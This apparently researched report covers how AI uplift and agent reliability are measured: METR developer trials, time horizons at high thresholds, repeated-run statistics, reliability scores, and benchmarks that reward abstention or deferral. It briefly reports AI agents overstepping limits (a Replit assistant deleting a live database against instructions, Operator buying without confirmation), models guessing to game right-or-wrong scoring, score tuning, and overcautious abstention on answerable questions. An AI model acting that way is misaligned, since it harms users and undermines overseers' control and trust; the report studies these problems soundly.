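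The trials also measure different outcomes. A developer can raise a task count by splitting one job into two, and AI makes it easy to write more code than a job needs. Becker and colleagues prevented this by defining the tasks before deciding which ones could involve AI. The choice of outcome can change the conclusion even within one dataset. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, researchers who studied over 100,000 developers linked coding agents to a 65% rise in proposed code changes but only a 20% rise in software releases, partly because people still had to review the code. Nate Rush, who helped run the 16-developer trial, told Davison in the IBM newsletter article *Does AI really make coding faster?* that time covers one aspect of productivity and that there is no "one right metric".

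### The trial that developers would not complete

METR, where Becker and Rush had run the first trial, began a second one with newer tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and younger projects. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

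METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do a randomly chosen half of their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

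Withholding tasks from a trial could distort its result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The saving over all ten is 22%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial records a saving of 5%, and no statistical method can recover the missing tasks from the remaining data.

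METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the real gain, though it can't say by how much. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to accept the condition they disliked. Time had also become harder to track, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was unclear which hours belonged to which task.

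None of the fixes METR is considering would solve every problem. Higher pay and a shorter, more intense trial might persuade developers to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from withholding work, but the trial would lose the realism of letting them choose their own. METR could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but the keenest AI users might then decline to take part.

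### What people say they gain

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal because nobody has to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower figures when asked about the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording.

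The gap between speed and value makes sense if people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may add little to the project. Counting that week as time saved would overstate what AI contributed.

There are also good reasons to doubt the value figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and heavy users may have been more likely to reply. METR examined seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they were more realistic or because they overcorrected.

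Looking back to March 2025, respondents also estimated that their work then was worth 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown in their first trial at that time. Both findings could be true because the two groups did different work, but the developers in that trial had also reported a gain that their measured times didn't show. OpenAI's question about what its researchers would give up to keep their agents has a similar weakness, because the answers reflect what people believe the agents are worth.

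### Why uplift is hard to measure

The trouble METR ran into is common. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials on subjects including biological risk, cybersecurity and education. Several problems came up repeatedly in the interviews, which were part of *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, a project led from the research institute RAND.

The AI may change during a trial. A researcher preparing a cybersecurity trial found that a model had started to refuse more requests after an update and that the old version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at the same point in their work, the trial still measures the effect of a changing product. But if some participants finish before the update and others start after it, they have in effect used different tools.

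Keeping AI away from the control group, the people who are supposed to work without it, is harder still. Anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot, whereas people in a drug trial usually can't get the drug outside the trial. When control participants secretly use AI, the two groups become more alike, so the measured uplift is usually too small. Some researchers lend participants restricted laptops, and others let them report AI use afterwards without penalty so that the analysis can exclude them. Even honest participants differ in the tools available to them, because ordinary search engines and code editors now include AI features.

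Results also depend on how much experience participants have with AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot may gain nothing from one today and a good deal after six months of practice, so a trial with beginners measures their inexperience along with the model. This matters most for safety decisions, where a developer wants to know what people will be able to do with a model a year or two after its release. Researchers can train participants first or report results by level of experience, but they can't yet recruit people with the experience that users will have by then.

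These trials are also slow and expensive to repeat. A laboratory can rerun an automated benchmark on a new model overnight, but an uplift trial needs new participants each time, with a median of 110 per study among those that Paskov and colleagues discussed. The model tested may be out of date by the time the study appears, and a developer can cite that to dismiss an unwelcome result.

### Uplift when nobody works without AI

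As AI spreads, comparing people who use it with people who don't becomes less useful as well as harder. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies, 95% of which had already introduced coding agents. A manager at one of them is unlikely to be deciding whether to use AI at all, and needs to know whether a new system is better than the one her staff already use.

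Uplift depends on what people had before. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot. Evaluators could therefore compare a new system with last year's by randomly assigning tasks to one or the other. Developers who refuse to work without AI might well accept this design. However, the difference between two good systems will usually be smaller than that between AI and no AI, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many observations. A laboratory would also have to keep the old model available and unchanged, and a series of small yearly gains could hide how much people's work had changed in total.

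Synergy is easier to measure where the AI is already better than the person, because the evaluator only has to compare the team with the AI alone, and nobody has to give up their tools. Becker and colleagues had some early evidence of how the AI performed alone. On projects from their trial, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution without help, but they typically left out documentation and important tests, which a developer would have had to add before the project could accept the code.

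## Success rates at high thresholds

An agent that gets a job right half the time can still help a person who spots and discards the bad attempts. If nobody checks, every failure takes effect. Suppose a success brings a benefit V and an unnoticed failure does harm L. Running the agent unchecked is then worthwhile only if its success rate is above L / (V + L). That threshold is 50% when the harm equals the benefit, and 99% when the harm is 99 times as large.

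A success threshold is the success rate a system must reach for a task to count as within its ability. The best-known time horizons use 50%, the easiest level to estimate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart with such a low threshold does not address reliability at all.

### From 50% to any other threshold

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper behind METR's current method, fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. The curve gives the chance of success as

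p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β. Solving for t gives the horizon at any threshold p:

tₚ = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On its original task suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, which is 0.093 times as long. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length raised to the power β, these figures imply that β is about 0.58, since the odds are 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%. At 99%, where the odds are 99 to 1, the same curve gives a horizon of about 7 seconds.

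A different curve gives a very different answer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that agents fail at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms decay. An agent would then have the same small chance of failing in each minute of human working time, and its horizon would be

tₚ = h log₂(1/p)

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) derives a similar rule by treating a task as a series of independent steps, each with the same small chance of error. Halving that chance roughly doubles the horizon at any fixed threshold.

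| Success threshold | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 98% | 22 seconds | 8 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

Neither column reliably indicates the 99% horizon. A few failures on tasks that should be trivial can flatten the whole logistic curve. METR (2026) tested this by counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes. A model that fails more than 1% of tasks at every length has no 99% horizon.

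The constant-rate curve assumes that the risk of failure is the same in every minute of every task, but agents do not fail that way. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the risk therefore depends on which task the agent gets. The curve also puts Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 93 minutes, more than three times the fitted figure.

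METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects the trend at higher thresholds to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which had doubling times of 212 and 213 days in the original data. But both of those trends come from the same fitted curves. If the slope of those curves, β, were the same for every model, the horizon at each threshold would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and all the doubling times would match. The agreement shows that β has stayed fairly steady, but it is weaker evidence about higher thresholds than a separate test at high reliability would be.

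### The latest 80% horizons

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | about 4 h |

The last 80% figure comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary in which Naam read the value off METR's chart. The first two rows use the original task suite and the last two use a larger one, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

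The 50% figures for the newest models are very uncertain because these models can do most of the tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A stricter threshold keeps the same tasks useful for longer. Marcus notes that even Claude Mythos Preview has plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%.

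Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks, using curves more flexible than the standard logistic model. They found that task difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but both values fall in that range, so the rise may reflect only a small improvement. On tasks held back from the fitting, the flexible curves did better than the logistic model on all 12 scores, including those aimed at the 80% level.

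How much the horizon shrinks at a stricter threshold also depends on the method. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from model performance instead of timing people, puts the frontier horizon at about 40 minutes for 80% success, a third of its 50% figure. In the table, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

METR thinks its 80% horizons are probably too low for the tasks it tests. Errors in the estimated task lengths lower them by perhaps a fifth, and fitting other reasonable curves raises them by up to 100%. But the tasks may be more forgiving than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes, citing METR's own list of limitations, that very few of them penalize a mistake. An agent that runs a faulty command can read the error message and try again, but one that pays the wrong supplier may not get the money back.

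Naam estimates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. METR-style extrapolations for current models are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, who might take up to ten times as long as someone who knows it well. Even a tenfold difference would leave the extrapolations three or four times too long. The company figures also depend on which jobs researchers chose to give the agents.

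*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations in METR's latest update, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks that are harder to score. In one task, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people have to judge every result, the hundreds of attempts that a high threshold requires become expensive.

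### One success or an unbroken run

Repeating the same task shows whether an agent can be relied on to do it again. Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

When p is 0.9, pass@8 is over 99.99% but pass^8 is only 43%. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can run eight versions of a program through good tests and keep one that works. If a company's agent handles eight refund requests unsupervised, pass^8 is the better measure because the agent needs to get all eight right.

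Agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, which gives a pass^8 of 43%. Another might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth, which gives a pass^8 of 90%. The second is much easier to manage, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and assign them to a person.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, with the success rates given by the logistic curve, the figure would have been about 60%. Raising an average success rate to the eighth power would therefore make such agents look less consistent than they are.

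Correlated errors limit what agents gain from checking each other, just as they limit human-AI teams. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Two copies with 10% error rates would therefore both fail on more than the 1% of tasks expected if their errors were independent.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

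A perfect record in a short test proves little. If an agent's true success rate is p, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is pⁿ. To claim a success rate of at least p with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs enough clean runs to bring pⁿ down to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. If one run fails, the requirement for 99% rises to about 470. When no runs fail, evaluators can estimate how many they need by dividing three by the failure rate they want to rule out.

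The runs must also resemble the work the agent will do. Running one easy task 300 times shows only that the agent can do that task. If repeated attempts at a task usually have the same result, an evaluator needs hundreds of different tasks, all with correct answer keys. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, so only a small number are close to any given length.

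Safety-critical industries aim for much higher success rates. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, testing this directly would take three billion flight hours without such an error, so engineers combine tests with other evidence. Pan and colleagues propose adapting these engineering methods to AI, including studies of how each component can fail, tests under deliberately harsh conditions, and monitoring after release.

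Pan and colleagues also require every reliability claim to define what counts as a failure and state the conditions under which the claim holds. A correct refund still counts as a failure if the agent exposed another customer's data while processing it. Changing the model, the instructions or a tool can invalidate the evidence, so the affected parts need new tests. A product that changes every month could need another 3,000 clean runs each time.

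### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 12 measures are meant to be separate from how often an agent succeeds. The Princeton researchers presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. For outcomes, each task receives a score of

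(2s − 1)²

where s is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes in five attempts score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues average these scores over all tasks, then combine them with measures of whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time.

Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. The score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The changes include rephrased instructions, tool failures and data in a different format.

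Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results:

1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues also report calibration, which is how closely the agent's confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination, which is whether successes receive higher confidence than failures. An agent that assigns 70% confidence to every task and succeeds on 70% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check.

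Safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does:

1 − (chance of a violation × average severity)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. The overall reliability score leaves out safety, because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe, and averages the other three dimensions. The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a serious violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation on 4%.

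The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, they reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and altered data formats.

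| Measure | Result in recent models |
|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | Still low, with little improvement |
| Robustness to tool failures and new formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rephrased instructions | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench, no clear gain on GAIA |
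| Safety | Fewer violations, most of them minor or moderate |

Accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways and don't always use the same one. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

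These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and lets it act). The τ-bench sample is especially small. A perfect record in all 130 standard runs would support a success rate of only about 98%, even if the runs were independent. If each of the 26 tasks were counted once, a perfect record would support a rate of about 89%.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the AI judge used to assess safety violations could be wrong. They also reduced random variation in the models' output where the settings allowed, which may have made agents look more reliable than they would be in use. When they dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of known errors in the benchmark, predictability improved for almost every agent, since a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident.

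An agent can also easily do well on these measures without being helpful. One that fails every task and always states zero confidence gets full marks for consistent outcomes and for predictability, so a buyer also needs the accuracy score.

### Does a high threshold favour assistance?

Reliability matters most where nobody checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. A person who reviews code can reject a bad suggestion, which helps explain why coding assistants spread before they were very reliable. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

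On one reading, high thresholds favour assistive AI. If laboratories reported the length of task their systems complete 99% of the time, their products would look ready for minutes or seconds of unsupervised work instead of hours, and buyers would have a reason to keep people involved. A reviewer can also bring an unreliable agent's work up to the 99% standard. If the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and the reviewer corrects nine in ten of its failures without spoiling any good results, 99% of the finished work is right.

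Developers could also read a threshold as the exact target they must meet to remove the person. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores before moving an agent from a trial into regular use. They also warn that companies could use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early, since a consistent agent may still pursue the wrong goal.

The horizon formulas give a rough estimate of how long agents will take to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is about six doublings below the 50% horizon if the failure rate is constant, and about eleven below it on the logistic curve. A doubling took about seven months in METR's original data, but Newsroom America gives four months for the chart as it stood before the November 2026 update. At the faster pace, the delay would be about two years with a constant failure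 rate and nearly four on the logistic curve. Both estimates assume that the trend continues and that the curves keep their shape, and nobody has tested either assumption at 99%.

Evaluators could instead score the person and the agent as one system. Pan and colleagues count an AI system's behaviour as reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. But the person's contribution to such a score shrinks as the agent improves. To reach 99%, a reviewer has to correct only half the failures of an agent that succeeds on 98% of tasks, and none of the failures of one that already succeeds on 99%. A government that wanted people to keep certain decisions after that point would have to require it directly.

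## Rewarding a system for abstaining or handing over

Correcting an agent's failures takes far less work if the agent flags the tasks it is unsure of. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so they give developers no reason to build such an agent. Some newer scores penalize mistakes more than abstentions, in which the system declines to answer or act because the chance of error is too high.

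### Why guessing pays

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A system with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from answering and zero from abstaining, so it always maximizes its expected score by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive is partly why language models keep hallucinating, or confidently stating plausible falsehoods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could still rank a fair answer with factual errors above "I don't know".

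A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, shows how accuracy can hide a large difference between two models. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini did better. When the instructions asked for a best guess on every question, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

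The incentive to guess is stronger when developers also train on the benchmark. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that is used for both training and testing and gives no credit for declining to answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper from MIT, reports that training with right-or-wrong rewards often worsens calibration. The researchers added a penalty to the reward based on the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so that a confident mistake loses more reward than a hesitant one. Both accuracy and calibration improved.

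### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the system to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the system's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The arithmetic is the same as for deciding whether to run an agent unchecked.

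At a target of 75%, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) Suppose one system answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong, so it scores 80 − 60 = 20. Another gets 70 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 25, so it scores 70 − 15 = 55 despite its lower accuracy.

| Confidence target | Cost of an error | 80 right, 20 wrong | 70 right, 5 wrong, 25 abstentions |
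|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 65 |
| 75% | 3 | 20 | 55 |
| 90% | 9 | −100 | 25 |

The ranking changes at a target of 40%. If the two systems differ only on the 25 questions the second one declined, the first got 10 of those right and 15 wrong, a success rate of 40%. Answering them is worthwhile only if the target is below 40%.

Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, as in earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to it, and to do this in established benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. Developers could dispute which penalty was fair if it weren't stated, and with separate tests a cautious model would win on the hallucination leaderboard but lose on the established one.

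Kalai and colleagues tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score when an error costs 1 | Same score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
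| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when errors were penalized. Scores rose even when the question didn't mention the penalty, so penalizing errors in the scoring was enough to make the safeguard worth adopting. Stating the penalty had a separate benefit. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't.

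With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the questions stated the stakes. They would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is limited because people rarely give a chatbot a confidence target. A model could learn to be careful when it sees the scoring rule but still guess in ordinary use.

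### Coverage and risk

In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and declines others. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the worked example, the first system has 100% coverage and 20% selective risk, while the second has 75% coverage and 6.7% selective risk (5 errors in 75 answers).

A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between a system's error rate (risk) and the share of questions it answers (coverage). The evaluator ranks the system's answers by confidence, keeps only the most confident tenth, then the top two-tenths and so on, and plots the error rate each time. Risk falls as coverage shrinks if the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise the curve is flat, and abstaining more means doing less work at the same error rate. Better calibration alone does not make a flat curve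 slope. The system must also get better at telling its successes from its failures, and Rabanser and colleagues found no consistent progress on this.

A buyer who can accept a 7% error rate can use the curve to find how much work the system can take on. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does not treat low coverage as a failure unless the risk is also known. Low risk is equally hard to interpret without the coverage.

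### Learning to defer

Abstention depends only on how likely the system is to be wrong. Deferral, which means passing a case to a person who is likelier to get it right, also depends on that person. If an error costs L and the person's time costs c, handing over case x is worthwhile when

eₘ(x) − eₕ(x) > c / L

where eₘ(x) and eₕ(x) are the chances that the machine and the human get that case wrong. Suppose an error costs $200 and a consultation costs $10, so the person must be at least five percentage points more accurate. The system should keep a case on which it is 70% likely to be right if the person is only 60% likely to be. It should hand over one on which it is 90% likely to be right if the person is 99% likely to be. A fixed confidence threshold of 80% would get both decisions wrong.

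The system therefore needs to estimate which cases a particular person handles well, usually by learning from that person's past answers. Madras and colleagues proposed an early method in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag report in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that a system trained with this method learned never to defer in one of their image experiments. The image classifier had learned its training examples almost perfectly, so it appeared to need less help during training than it would on new images.

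Mozannar and Sontag used a different method to train the classifier and the hand-over rule together. One of their tests used photographs in 100 categories and simulated experts, who were right 94% of the time in the categories they knew and guessed at random in the others. When experts knew between 30 and 90 categories, the new method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than deferring based on confidence. The gain was modest even though these experts' strengths were unusually easy to learn, whereas a real radiologist's accuracy may depend on the time of day, the workload and what the machine has just suggested.

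*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns which expert should receive a case and what extra information to obtain for that expert, taking into account the fees for both. In the medical studies of human-AI teams, clinicians decided when to overrule the AI and often chose badly. With learning to defer, the system decides who handles each case. It may make that decision better, but people are then in charge only of the cases it sends them.

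### What the 2026 scores show

A prominent test that penalises errors is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which an AI agent wrote from authoritative sources. Models answer without web search, and their instructions say that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is

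100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

An error therefore subtracts one point, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. The test also measures a hallucination rate, which is the number of questions a model answers wrongly as a share of those it answers wrongly, partially or not at all.

Only three of the 36 models in the launch paper scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon scored 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes the gain mainly to greater accuracy. The top score on later leaderboards from Artificial Analysis rose to 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 43 (Claude Fable 5) and 44 (GPT-6 Astra). In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads its new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48.

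The published figures are enough to work out roughly how often several of these models were wrong.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 54% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | original | 65% | 22% | 63% | 43 |
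| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Wrong answers became rarer after the test appeared, but often because models answered more questions correctly rather than because they guessed less. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the share of wrong answers fell by 12 points while the hallucination rate rose slightly. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* reports that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its peers but abstained less often. The hallucination rate also rose between Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5. Part of these rises could come from question difficulty, since a model that answers more questions correctly fails only on the harder ones.

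Other developers did reduce guessing. The rate for xAI's models fell from 64% for Grok 4 to 17% for a version of Grok 4.20, both on the original test. The rate for Google's models fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, a drop probably too large for the new questions to explain.

It is unclear whether the score caused any of this. Developers had a commercial reason to respond, because Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience in its headline index (*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the index's revision). Anthropic also reported a score with the same one-point penalty for Claude Opus 4.6. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declined most SimpleQA questions, before AA-Omniscience existed, and nobody can observe what these companies would have built without the test.

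The choice of penalty also affects which model scores higher. With no penalty for errors, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to 59. If each error lost three points, the same answers would put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead by about 45 to 2.

### Agents that ask first

An agent that could do the work perfectly may still be unsure what the user wants. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives agents complete and incomplete versions of the same task and checks both against what the user intended. It scores task completion separately from whether the agent respected the user's constraints, because an agent may be right to leave a task unfinished while it waits for a necessary answer. Only a request to the user or controller for information or permission counts as clarification.

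The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it decides when to ask, since an agent that always asks will never miss a vague instruction. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to make this decision, therefore reports both that its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and that it chose correctly between asking and proceeding on 84% of all instructions, including clear ones. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed widely in how often they chose correctly. HiL-Bench, one of several tests that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews, penalises both needless questions and failures to ask.

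The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied software tasks in which an agent could question a simulated user, played by a language model, before starting work. Extra questions could take up the user's effort without improving the result, and irrelevant material in the replies could cancel out any benefit.

Stopping matters most before an action that nobody can undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An agent should ask when the chance of error multiplied by the harm exceeds the cost of the interruption. If an interruption costs $3, a 5% chance of a $20 mistake doesn't justify a question, but a 1% chance of losing a $50,000 database does. AA-Omniscience penalizes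 every error equally, so it can't reward an agent for being more careful with the database.

### Scoring well without being useful

The easiest way for a model to avoid errors is to decline every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that did this on AA-Omniscience would have ranked fourth of 36 at launch. At today's scores, it would be far behind. A model can still achieve a low hallucination rate this way. Artificial Analysis reports that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the last version of the original test.

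*Know2Guess* (2026) measures excessive caution by including both questions that a model should answer and questions on which it should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained every time it should have, but also on 36% of the questions it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B had the best overall result, abstaining on 92% of the questions where it should have and on about 6% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B abstained too rarely, doing so on only 11% of the questions where it should have.

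A developer can also tune a model's confidence to the test. If a test deducts one point for each error, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, which would be reckless for questions about drug doses. Keeping questions secret doesn't prevent this, because a model tuned to the 50% threshold would do equally well on public and private questions. Artificial Analysis found almost identical scores on its public and private questions across 86 models, which suggests that the models had not memorised the public ones but doesn't rule out this kind of tuning. Testing at several stated penalties is a better defence, especially if evaluators add realistic tasks in which the model has to judge the stakes itself.

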